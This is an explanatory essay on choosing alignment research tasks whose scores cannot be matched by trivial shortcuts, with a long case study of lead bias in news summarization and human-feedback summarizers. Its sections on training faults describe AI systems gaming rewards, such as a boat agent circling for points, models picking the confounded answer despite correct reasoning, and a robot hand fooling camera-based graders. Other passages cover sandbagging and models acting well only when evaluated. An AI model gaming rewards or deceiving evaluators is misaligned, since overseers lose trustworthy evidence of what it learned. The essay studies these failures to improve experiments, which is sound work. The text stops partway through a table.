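# Choosing alignment research tasks where trivial heuristics cannot pass as success

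## Why the choice of task decides what an alignment experiment can show

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train or test a model, score its behavior on a set of problems, and treat the score as a sign of what the model has learned. The choice of problems strongly affects how well the score supports that conclusion.

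Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method produces models that summarize news articles faithfully. It trains a model and tests it on 200 articles the model has never seen, and graders accept 180 of the summaries. Then a colleague writes a one-line program that copies the first three sentences of each article (a baseline researchers call lead-3), and the graders accept 178. The model may have learned to find what matters in an article and report it correctly, or it may have learned to copy from the top. Either would have earned about the same score, so the team can learn almost nothing from the score about which one happened.

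### What counts as the task

Faithful summarization is the *intended objective* here, meaning what the designers want the model to learn or do. The share of accepted summaries is a *proxy score*, a number used in place of the objective because nobody can measure the objective directly. A *shortcut* is any feature or rule that earns a good score without meeting the objective, and a *trivial heuristic* is a shortcut simple enough to state in a sentence, such as "copy the opening" or "refuse every request". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut slightly more narrowly, as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. People usually discover a shortcut through that failure, but the rule was already a shortcut before it failed.

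Whether copying the opening works depends on the graders and the metric as well as the articles. Graders who check each summary against the whole text, and mark it down for missing a correction in the ninth paragraph, will reject many copied openings that graders who skim would accept. An automatic metric that counts words shared with a reference summary will reward copying whenever the reference writer also drew on the opening. It therefore makes more sense to examine the whole *task* for shortcuts, meaning the inputs, instructions, graders and metric together, than to examine the dataset alone.

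The team needs what psychologists call *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes two ways a test can lose it: the test can leave out part of the construct, or factors irrelevant to the construct can influence the result. The summarization test has both problems, because it never requires the model to find anything deep in an article and it rewards a sentence for its position. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. That count included fairly light evidence, such as a suggestion that the design better captured what users want.

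### What a high score is evidence for

The argument about the summarizer is an argument about probability, and it takes one line to write down. Let F be the hypothesis that the model learned to summarize faithfully, and C the hypothesis that it learned to copy the opening. After the model passes the test,

odds of F against C = (odds before the test) × P(pass | F) / P(pass | C)

The test result affects the calculation only through the fraction on the right, the *likelihood ratio*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls this principle the General Law of Likelihood: evidence supports one hypothesis over an incompatible one if and only if the evidence is more probable under the first, and the ratio measures how strong the support is.

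Suppose the team had set the pass mark at 170 accepted summaries. A faithful summarizer would reach it with probability 0.9, because graders are fussy and training is noisy. A copier would reach it with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so if the team started at even odds, a pass would raise its confidence that the model summarizes faithfully from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

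Suppose the team keeps the model and training method the same but tests on articles whose main point comes late. These articles are slightly harder to summarize, so a faithful summarizer passes with probability 0.85, while a copier passes with probability 0.05. The ratio is 17, so starting from the same even odds, a pass makes it 94 percent likely that the model is a faithful summarizer.

Even odds probably overstate the chance of F. When two rules fit the data equally well, a learning algorithm has some tendency to settle on the simpler one, which is often the heuristic. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example in which the intended rule accepts strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training set contains only two such strings, a list of those two can be shorter than a program that counts. A learner that picks the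 shortest fitting rule may then pick the list, which rejects every longer string it should accept. Suppose the team therefore considers copying four times as likely as faithful summarization before it sees any results. It would then be 22 percent confident in F after a pass on the easy test and 81 percent confident after a pass on the harder one.

A task is useful when the best achievable score is well above the best heuristic's score. This gap is the *headroom above the heuristic*, and making a task harder can shrink it. If the articles are so difficult that a faithful summarizer passes with probability 0.06 and a copier with probability 0.05, the ratio is 1.2, and a pass is again very weak evidence that the model summarizes faithfully.

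The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing is much the same. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarizes it as the idea that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have exposed a flaw if there had been one. If the flaw is copying, the easy test exposes it 20% of the time and the harder test 95% of the time.

The calculation compares only two named hypotheses. A ratio of 17 against copying the opening doesn't show whether the model has instead learned to pick out sentences containing numbers. Researchers have to think of the rival rules and calculate, or preferably measure, how each one scores.

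### Training data, test data and reward from human comparisons

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to split the data at random, train on one part and test on the other. The test items are then new to the model but come from the same distribution as the training items (they are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d.). This catches a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because any regularity that runs through the training data also runs through the test data.

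Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. No i.i.d. test can distinguish between at least three rules that the network could be using: sorting by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, the network's performance fell to random guessing, so it had been using location. Data that differ systematically from the training data are *out-of-distribution*, and a test on them is informative when the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers.

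For objectives like "summarize well", nobody can write down the correct output to train toward, and researchers often learn a reward from human judgments instead. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did this for simulated agents, with people choosing between short segments of behavior. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the approach to summaries in three steps:

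1. Labelers see a text with two candidate summaries and pick the better one.
2. A *reward model* learns to predict those picks. It assigns each summary y a number r(y), and training adjusts the numbers so that the probability of a labeler preferring y₁ to y₀ comes out as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₀))). Only differences matter: equal numbers mean a coin flip, and a lead of 2 means about 88 percent.
3. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, then adjusts the summarizer to produce summaries that the reward model scores highly. A penalty grows as the summarizer drifts from the model it started as, partly to keep its outputs close to the kind the reward model has seen.

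In the third step, the summarizer trains against a reward model that predicts what labelers pick. The reward model can learn any rule of thumb the labelers rely on, and the summarizer can then learn it from the reward model.

### Three different faults

People tend to lump together three things that can go wrong with a task. They have different causes and need different repairs.

The mildest problem is that a heuristic can pass the test, even though the model may be fine. The stars-and-moons network would have scored just as well on its i.i.d. test if it had learned shape, so the experimenters could not tell from the score whether it had. This can be fixed by changing the test, without retraining the model.

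It is worse if training rewards the heuristic, because training may then push the model toward the wrong rule. Sometimes this happens because the reward is mistaken. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers used the in-game score as the reward and assumed it would track finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, and averaged about 20 percent more points than human players. It also scored more than any boat could by completing the course normally, so a sufficiently high score is evidence that the agent is not pursuing the intended objective. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or there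 had been no lagoon, which is another reason to count the whole environment as part of the task.

A reward can also be always correct and still fail to favor the objective. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned grade-school math problems into four-option questions and trained language models on a version where the correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and just picking A earned the same reward. On test questions with shuffled options, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 82 to 31 percent, and its rate of choosing A rose from 26 to 94 percent. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning but chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, this happened on 19 percent of the questions according to a mechanical check and 66 percent according to another language model.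 These estimates are too far apart to put much weight on the exact rate.

The larger Qwen2.5 models, though, kept high accuracy after the same training. A model can learn a heuristic that earns the reward, but whether a given model does is an empirical question. Finding that a heuristic would have worked is therefore a reason to doubt the experiment, but it doesn't show that the model used the heuristic.

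The most awkward case is when human graders use the heuristic themselves. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, people judged from a single camera angle whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The team fixed this by adding visual cues to help the graders judge depth.

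Text has no such simple cue to add. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that output length systematically confounds human preference judgments, and that annotators reward answers that match the user's beliefs. Reward models pick up similar biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured an 89.5 percent preference for structured responses and a 60.1 percent preference for verbose ones, and traced such biases to the data used to train reward models. Some of this may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be a better one. But the same sort of people usually supply both the training signal and the final evaluation, so a model that has learned to please them with long answers will pass a test they grade. Hiring more of them makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the bias. To fix this, the experimenter has to change what the graders know or what they look for.

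### Why this matters more for alignment

Shortcuts also do damage in ordinary benchmarking. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays by recognizing which hospital had taken the scan. But ordinary benchmarks usually measure how well a system performs, so a shortcut leads to an overestimate. An alignment experiment is meant to determine which objective the model learned, and if a heuristic earns the same score as the intended objective, the result can't show which of the two the model learned.

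In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended objective from the *behavioral objective*, the one a system appears to optimize when conditions change. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles expertly and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin. They argue that this kind of failure can be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

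*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training it shared the world with an expert that did so, and it learned to follow the expert. When paired with a companion that always went in the wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative reward, though standing still or moving at random would usually have earned about zero. The training reward had been correct throughout, so the paper calls this failure *goal misgeneralization*, a term that also fits the always-A experiment. It distinguishes this from *specification gaming*, where the reward itself is flawed, as in CoastRunners.

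*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a model can detect signs that it is being evaluated, good behavior in a finite test does not identify its objective, because the evidence also fits models that comply when tested and behave differently elsewhere. That seems right, and a better choice of task will not get around it. But many experiments have yet to rule out explanations much cruder than "behaves well only when tested". The paper also allows that behavioral tests can find concrete failures and put bounds on behavior within the conditions tested. Such tests can readily show that a model does more than copy the opening.

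The same discipline applies to alarming results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs. The paper's modern example is an experiment on *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly and it did. A model that simply follows instructions would have done the same, so the likelihood ratio between a worrying tendency to sandbag and plain obedience was close to one.

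## Measurements of lead bias in news summarization

Since at least 1995, researchers have compared news summarizers with the simple heuristic of copying an article's opening. The heuristic works because news stories by convention give the most important facts first and the detail and background afterward, an order known as the *inverted pyramid*. The resulting concentration of important content at the top of articles is called *lead bias*. Summarizers learn from such articles to select mostly from the top, and this tendency is also called lead bias.

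Most of the measurements use CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of about 313,000 articles from the two outlets, each with bullet points that serve as the reference summary. *Make Lead Bias in Your Favor* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the articles average 684 words and the summaries 49.

The usual metric is ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with the reference. The simplest version counts single words:

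ROUGE-1 recall = (reference words matched in the summary) / (words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "The mayor resigned after the audit" and a system writes "The mayor quit on Monday after an audit". The system matches four of the reference's six words ("mayor", "after", "audit" and one of the two uses of "the"), so its recall is 4/6, or 0.67. It gets no credit for "quit", though "quit" means the same as "resigned". The nonsense sentence "The audit resigned after the mayor" would have a recall of 1.

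ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words instead. The sensible summary matches one of the reference's five pairs (0.2), and the nonsense sentence matches four (0.8). ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Papers usually multiply the scores by 100, and many report F1, which combines recall with the share of the summary's words that match, so a system can't raise its score just by writing more.

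### How the lead compares with trained systems

In the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of shared evaluations in the early 2000s, systems that summarized single news stories had trouble beating a summary that just copied the article's opening. Neural networks with far more training data changed this less than one might expect. In *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018) tested twelve neural designs on six collections, three of them news. All twelve were *extractive*, meaning they built summaries by selecting whole sentences from the source. The lead baseline copied the opening up to a word limit. An "oracle" that chose sentences using the human-written reference summary gave a rough ceiling on performance.

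| Collection | Lead | Best trained system | Oracle | Share of lead-to-oracle gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 24.4 | 25.6 | 36.2 | 10% |
| New York Times (news) | 32.3 | 35.9 | 48.9 | 22% |
| DUC 2002 (news) | 21.5 | 23.1 | 31.8 | 16% |
| Reddit (personal stories) | 10.9 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 51% |
| AMI (office meetings) | 2.0 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 61% |
| PubMed (medical articles) | 9.3 | 17.7 | 25.0 | 54% |

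The scores are ROUGE-2 recall, and the last column is (best − lead) / (oracle − lead). The oracle uses the reference summary, which real systems can't see, so 100 percent is not a realistic target. The contrast between news and the other domains is still large, although the Reddit and AMI test sets are small, with 48 stories and 20 meetings.

Other systems of the period scored similarly. In *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) reported a ROUGE-1 F1 score of 40.06 for lead-3 on CNN/Daily Mail. Refresh scored 40.0, although it did slightly better than lead-3 on the other two ROUGE measures. NeuSum scored 40.15, and BanditSum, the strongest existing system they tested, scored 41.68.

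Many of these systems also chose the same sentences as the baseline. One of Kedzie and colleagues' networks took 58 percent of its CNN/Daily Mail sentences from the lead, and BanditSum took about 70 percent. *Neural Document Summarization by Jointly Learning to Score and Select Sentences* (2018) reports 81 percent for an earlier neural system. The oracle took only 27 percent, so there were better sentences further down.

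### Whether the models learned position or content

A model could choose opening sentences because it recognizes that they're important, or because they come first. To separate these explanations, Kedzie and colleagues trained a model on articles whose sentences had been shuffled, then tested it on articles in their normal order. If the original model had relied on content alone, shuffling should have had little effect on scores. ROUGE-2 fell from 25.6 to 21.7 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 35.7 to 25.6 on the New York Times. It barely changed on Reddit and rose slightly on AMI.

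Grenander and colleagues later described this drop as confined to news, but the PubMed score also fell, from 17.7 to 14.9. The lead is a poor summary of a medical article, so the PubMed model had presumably learned some other positional cue, perhaps from the fixed order of sections in a journal paper. Position can therefore be a shortcut even where lead-3 scores badly.

Kedzie and colleagues also blanked out classes of words. Removing every noun from both the training and test data lowered one model's score from 25.4 to 25.3 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 5.5 to 3.8 on the meetings. Since its news score barely changed, the model can't be relying much on what a news story is about.

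Shuffling has a weakness as an experiment, because it destroys the coherence of the text along with the order. Grenander and colleagues therefore distorted the articles in several ways and tested BanditSum across the versions. These scores are averages of three ROUGE measures:

| | Tested on normal order | Tested on reversed order | Tested on shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 32.68 | 17.94 | 22.81 |
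| Trained on normal order | 33.85 | 20.71 | 26.18 |
| Trained on reversed order | 21.35 | 33.59 | 26.32 |
| Trained on shuffled order | 30.88 | 29.79 | 29.70 |

The model trained on reversed articles did well on reversed articles and badly on normal ones, nearly the opposite of the ordinary model. Both models had learned which end of the document to rely on. The model trained on shuffled articles couldn't learn that, and it did about equally well whatever the sentence order.

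The ordinary test, however, ranks that model below lead-3, by 1.8 points. On reversed articles it beats lead-3 by almost 12. A team that used the standard benchmark to choose between a model forced to rely on the sentences themselves and a program that copies the top would choose the program. (Even shuffled training may not remove every trace of position, since opening sentences have a recognizable style, but it removes the easiest one.)

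But BanditSum did more than copy the lead. When the experimenters inserted one irrelevant sentence at the top of each article, lead-3 lost 5.0 points and BanditSum lost only 2.1, so BanditSum could often detect that the sentence was out of place.

The most direct way to measure how well a summarizer can score using sentence position alone is to train one without any text. In *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021) trained one summarizer on sentences and their positions, and another on positions only. On CNN/Daily Mail, the first had a ROUGE-1 score of 41.02 and the second 40.13, so access to the article's text added only 0.89 points.

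Average scores don't show how summarizers do on articles that don't follow the inverted pyramid. One story in the collection opens with a few rhetorical lines about the consequences of standing up for one's beliefs. Its reference summary is about an Indiana pizzeria that closed after an online threat. The owners had said they would refuse to cater a same-sex wedding. Lead-3 misses all of this. Grenander and colleagues collected the 100 test articles whose best summary sentences came latest. Lead-3 scored 20.2 on them, BanditSum 21.6 and the oracle 42.2. So on articles where the important content is harder to find, BanditSum did hardly better than copying the first three sentences.

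### Training the habit out

Xing and colleagues tried to remove positional information from inside the summarizer. Their method alternates between two steps, after some ordinary training:

1. Freeze the summarizer and train a second network, the adversary, to guess from the summarizer's internal representation of a sentence which tenth of the article it came from.
2. Freeze the adversary and update the summarizer so that it still selects good sentences but leaves the adversary guessing evenly among the ten positions.

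They add fresh adversaries as training goes on, because a summarizer facing only one tends to hide the position in a different form.

The adversarial method was trained on CNN/Daily Mail and tested there and on XSum, a collection of BBC articles where the lead scores much worse as a summary. It lowered mean ROUGE by 0.09 points on CNN/Daily Mail and raised it by 0.29 on XSum. Withholding position from the summarizer raised the XSum score more, by 1.10 points, but lowered the CNN/Daily Mail score by 3.03. The same study also built its own version of Grenander and colleagues' test. On the 100 articles in it whose summary content appears latest, the adversarial method raised the score from 22.65 to 22.85, while the oracle scored 43.81.

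Grenander and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed BanditSum to spread its scores across the sentences that resembled the reference summary. This had a similarly modest effect, lowering overlap with the lead from 70 to 65 percent and raising ROUGE by about 0.15 points.

These gains are real but very small. Discouraging a shortcut does not by itself teach a model to find important content, and the results on articles whose important content comes late suggest that these models mostly lacked that ability.

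### Datasets where the lead is weaker

XSum's summaries are one sentence long and average 23 words, so a system has to be much more selective or combine much more of the article into each sentence. The summaries are also heavily reworded, with more than 80 percent of their two-word sequences absent from the article, compared with more than half in CNN/Daily Mail. In Xing and colleagues' tests, copying the first sentence scored 16.3 ROUGE-1 on XSum, while lead-3 scored 40.3 on CNN/Daily Mail.

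Evidence conflicts on whether important content in XSum is spread through the article. Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, matched each summary sentence to the article sentence with the most similar vocabulary. By that method, the XSum reference summaries drew evenly on all parts of the article, while summaries by language models such as GPT-3.5 drew more on the opening.

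Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, instead used a neural network that judges similarity of meaning. On a scale from 0 (start) to 1 (end), they put the average source position of XSum reference summaries at 0.31, almost the same as the 0.32 for CNN/Daily Mail. Checked against expert annotations on XSum, 78 percent of the source sentences their method picked were correct, compared with 50 percent for matching two-word sequences. They didn't validate Chhabra and colleagues' exact method, but it also depends on shared words, so I expect heavy rewording to make it less accurate.

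If Rahimi and colleagues are right, the lead scores poorly on XSum partly because the reference writers rephrased it. A low lead-3 score then shows that copying the first three sentences won't pass, but a model could still pass by paraphrasing the top of the article. An experimenter who needs articles whose key content comes late has to check where that content is.

### When copying the lead is a fair solution

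Reporters deliberately put the main facts at the top, and Stiennon and colleagues' labelers even preferred an article's first three sentences (lead-3) to the human-written reference summaries. Zhu and colleagues used this convention to create training data without human labeling. They removed the first three sentences from news articles and trained models to write those sentences from the rest. A model can't do this by copying the opening, because the opening isn't in its input.

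Filtering removed about 95 percent of the articles, mostly because their openings shared too few words with what followed, and left 21.4 million. Further training BART, a general-purpose language model, on these articles raised ROUGE-1 by 13.7 percent on DUC 2003 and 6.9 percent on XSum, without any human-written summaries. So the lead can carry plenty of useful information about what matters, at least after the bad leads are filtered out.

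Chhabra and colleagues argue that a summary that draws heavily on the lead is biased only if human summaries of the same material do not. They divide each article into ten parts, record which parts the summaries draw on, and measure how far the model's distribution is from the human one. Xing and colleagues likewise accept a summarizer that reflects the biases of its training data if it will only summarize similar documents.

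If a newspaper wants a product that writes acceptable summaries of its own stories, and the openings are acceptable summaries, then copying them seems to meet the intended objective and not to be a shortcut. But copying doesn't show an experimenter whether training taught the model to judge what matters in a text. Matching the human distribution doesn't show this either, since a program could pick positions at random in the proportions humans use and get a perfect result on Chhabra and colleagues' measure without reading anything.

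### What remains in current language models

Modern language models write summaries in their own words, and most don't need training on CNN/Daily Mail to do it. They seem to favor the opening much less than the 2018 systems did. Rahimi and colleagues found that five small or older models drew on later parts of news articles than the human references did. On CNN/Daily Mail, the models' average positions were 0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.32 for the human references. When the researchers joined two articles and swapped the order, most models took somewhat more from whichever article came second, usually by less than one sentence.

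Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, asked seven models for summaries of 10 to 100 words and tracked which words remained at the shorter lengths. The models showed a moderate bias toward early content, smaller than that of a baseline built from the first words of the document. The bias was strongest on CNN/Daily Mail, as one would expect if the models were partly following the structure of the articles.

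Some imbalance does show up elsewhere. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) flagged 5.9 percent of summaries of interviews and product reviews as focusing too much on the beginning. Its measure flags any summary that resembles the first third of the text noticeably more than the middle third, even when the first third deserves the attention. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that models summarized the beginning and end of long documents faithfully but neglected the middle, which a test for lead bias alone could miss.

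The closest test on recent frontier models comes from Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) of the highlighting company Glasp, in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*. They had models rank the sentences of 120 web documents and kept the top fifth. To rule out position, they compared each sentence that many readers had highlighted with unhighlighted sentences of similar length and position in the same document. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4 percent of the highlighted sentences and 19.9 percent of the others. Its advantage was about the same as a single human reader's, and Claude Opus 5 did slightly better, so these models clearly use something besides position. Simple word-counting methods, one of them from 1958, recovered roughly half the effect, which makes them a sensible next baseline after lead-3. The models' advantage hardly shrank when the researchers also controlled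 for how much vocabulary a sentence shared with the rest of its document.

Results from question answering are similar. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the relevant document at different positions among twenty. In English, accuracy varied with position by 6.8 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Position effects nearly vanished in models that reason at length before answering, but they remain a concern for experiments with small models.

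Better models don't fix the benchmark, though, because Lead-3 still scores 40 points on CNN/Daily Mail. A model that includes an important fact from the ninth paragraph may even lose points if the reference summary covers only the first three.

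## Two experiments that trained summarizers from human feedback

Human graders can reward copying, just as ROUGE does. OpenAI found this in 2019, when it trained summarizers on people's judgments of their output. For a second study in 2020, it trained on Reddit posts, mainly because copying the opening of a news article works so well as a summary. Six researchers worked on both studies, so the two papers show how a team found a shortcut and then tried to prevent it.

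### A model that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They trained one summarizer on CNN/Daily Mail and another on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts. The short summaries that posters wrote of their own posts serve as the references.

For each text, labelers from Scale AI picked the best of four candidate summaries, and the team trained the reward model on these picks. Each summarizer's training used 60,000 labels. During training, the team collected these labels, so that labelers judged the current model's summaries, and retrained the reward model 19 times.

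To compare two systems, the team had three labelers judge their summaries of each of 1,024 texts and took the majority vote:

| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model beats human-written reference | 96% | 84% |
| Trained model beats a model trained to imitate the references | 97% | 80% |
| Lead-3 beats human-written reference | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 beats trained model | 55% | 60% |

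The trained summarizer won 96 percent of comparisons with human writers, but lead-3, which just copies an article's first three sentences, won 97 percent. The summarizer's win rate is therefore about equally likely whether it learned to summarize or to copy.

The model had learned to copy. In its TL;DR summaries, 71 percent of the sentences came word for word from the post, and on CNN/Daily Mail 98 percent came from the article. Before training on human feedback, GPT-2 had copied about 4 percent of its sentences on TL;DR and about 8 percent on CNN/Daily Mail.

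The model was selective about what it copied. It began 28.3 percent of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but only 0.2 percent when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay". GPT-2 also skipped these openings before any human feedback, so despite this apparent judgment about content, Ziegler and colleagues could not establish that the reward model had learned anything more than to reward copying.

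### Why the labelers chose copies

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to mark down summaries containing information absent from the text but didn't mention copying, so the fault would lie with the instructions, which the labelers followed. GPT-2 also made many mistakes when it paraphrased. They checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found the copying model accurate in 26 for TL;DR and 29 for CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained to imitate the references. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying.

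That doesn't explain why labelers preferred copies to summaries written by people. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the study, reports that its authors disagreed with the labelers and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The post's other explanation is that labelers wanted to work quickly and followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it," because checking whether a summary copies is much quicker than judging whether it's good. If labelers did follow that rule, the summarizer learned a trivial heuristic from them.

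The researchers inferred this from the preferences. A direct test would have been to show labelers passages that were copied from the text but missed its point.

The agreement figures give the idea some indirect support. On TL;DR, two labelers picked the same summary out of four 46 percent of the time, while a labeler and an author did so 38 percent of the time. (These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives 46 percent for authors with labelers, apparently from the wrong row of the appendix table.) If the labelers had been careless, they should have agreed with each other less often than with a careful author. This happened on another of the study's tasks, choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story, where labelers agreed with each other 38 percent of the time and with an author 44 percent. On summaries, the labelers seem to have shared a criterion that the authors did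 not. This is weak evidence, though, because the margins of error are 2 and 5 points.

Scale's quality control would probably have missed such a habit. Scale mixed in test questions on which trusted labelers had agreed, and dropped workers who did badly on them. But the summaries in those questions came from the original GPT-2. As training changed the model's style, labelers could have told the test questions from the real ones, taken care with the tests and rushed the rest. Ziegler and colleagues also call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it.

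### Moving to Reddit and rechecking the news

Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and collected human feedback only on Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They chose TL;DR over CNN/Daily Mail mainly because simple extractive baselines did very well on CNN/Daily Mail but poorly on TL;DR in their human evaluations. They used CNN/Daily Mail only to test whether the resulting skill transferred to news.

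They also investigated why lead-3 did so well on news. Labelers gave its summaries an average score of 6.23 on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave the reference summaries 5.54. No system in the comparison scored higher than lead-3. T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset, got 5.92.

One suspect was length, because lead-3 averaged 475 characters and the references 314. Among the lead-3 summaries, every extra 100 characters went with another 0.34 points. Shortening lead-3 to the length of the references would therefore give

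6.23 − 0.34 × (475 − 314)/100 = 5.68

Length accounts for about 0.55 of the 0.69-point gap on this estimate, which still leaves lead-3 slightly ahead.

The researchers then read a sample of the judgments. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had rated lead-3 at least 3 points above the reference, while the reverse happened in only 7. The labelers' explanations for the 20 made sense. Thirteen of the references omitted a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. This is probably because the references are the "highlights" from the news sites, which are often written for someone who has already seen the headline. Leaving out the 20 cases would have raised the references' relative score by about half a point.

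This weakens part of the 2019 diagnosis. The 2019 team had considered the references accurate and blamed the labelers for preferring copies. A year later, a team that included most of them examined the worst disagreements on news and agreed with the labelers. They explained only the extreme cases, but those are common enough to matter. Lead-3 was beating poor references, so more diligent graders wouldn't have made CNN/Daily Mail a good task.

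### The other safeguards

The team kept only those TL;DR references with 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) and defined the task as writing the best possible summary in under 48 tokens. This limited how much a model could gain by writing more, and it made the lengths of the model's summaries and the references overlap, which the team needed for a fair comparison. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's post about the study, the team reported that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models converged to the longest length allowed.

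**A length-controlled comparison.** To estimate how the models would do at equal length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It has one term for each system and one for length:

log odds that A beats B = quality of A − quality of B + c × log(length of A / length of B)

Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate against the references then fell from 70 to 65 percent, or from 0.85 to 0.62 in log odds, so most of the advantage remained. Length explained a larger share, about a third, of the model's lead over a same-sized model trained only to imitate the references.

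A longer summary can be better because it covers more, and the length correction removes that benefit along with any irrational preference for length. The regression also assumes that length helps every system equally, but in the news ratings an extra 100 characters was associated with 0.14 more points for the references and 1.28 more for the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback.

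The method is more reliable when the summaries being compared overlap in length, as they do on TL;DR. On news, OpenAI claimed that its larger model beat the references once it controlled for length. But the model's summaries averaged 175 characters, with a standard deviation of 30, so adjusting them to the references' 314 requires extrapolating by more than four standard deviations. Extending the same line to the length of lead-3 gives a rating of 7.9, which is above the scale's maximum of 7.

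To check for copying, the team found the longest sequence of adjacent-word pairs that a summary shared with its source, in the same order but allowing gaps, and divided its length by the number of pairs in the summary. On TL;DR, this overlap was 46.0 percent for the larger model trained on human feedback and 48.9 percent for the same-sized imitator. For the smaller models, it was 53.3 percent with human feedback and 49.0 percent for the imitator. Neither feedback-trained model had collapsed into copying, although the smaller one copied slightly more than its imitator.

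This is weaker evidence about the labelers than it seems, because the 2020 models started from a model already trained to imitate human summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues tried that starting point without changing their pool of labelers, sentence copying fell from 71 to 6 percent on TL;DR and from 98 to 30 percent on CNN/Daily Mail. The labelers still preferred the full copier, by 80 to 20 and 74 to 26. So a model can copy little even when its graders would reward copying.

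A better check is how often graders pick the summary that copies more. On TL;DR summaries from the smaller imitator, the 2020 labelers picked it 58.0 percent of the time and the researchers 62.3 percent. The researchers had no reason to rush, which suggests that the remaining preference for copying was mostly about accuracy. On summaries from the final model, the labelers picked the one that copied more only 52.7 percent of the time.

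**Closer work with labelers.** OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. It trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and showed them where they disagreed with others. Before seeing each post, labelers also had to write down what they thought its summary meant. They couldn't check for copying without the post, so they had to read the summary first.

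The two studies' agreement rates aren't directly comparable, because labelers chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020. The numbers in parentheses rescale agreement on TL;DR so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| | Chance | Between researchers | Between researchers and labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25% | 61% (0.48) | 38% (0.17) |
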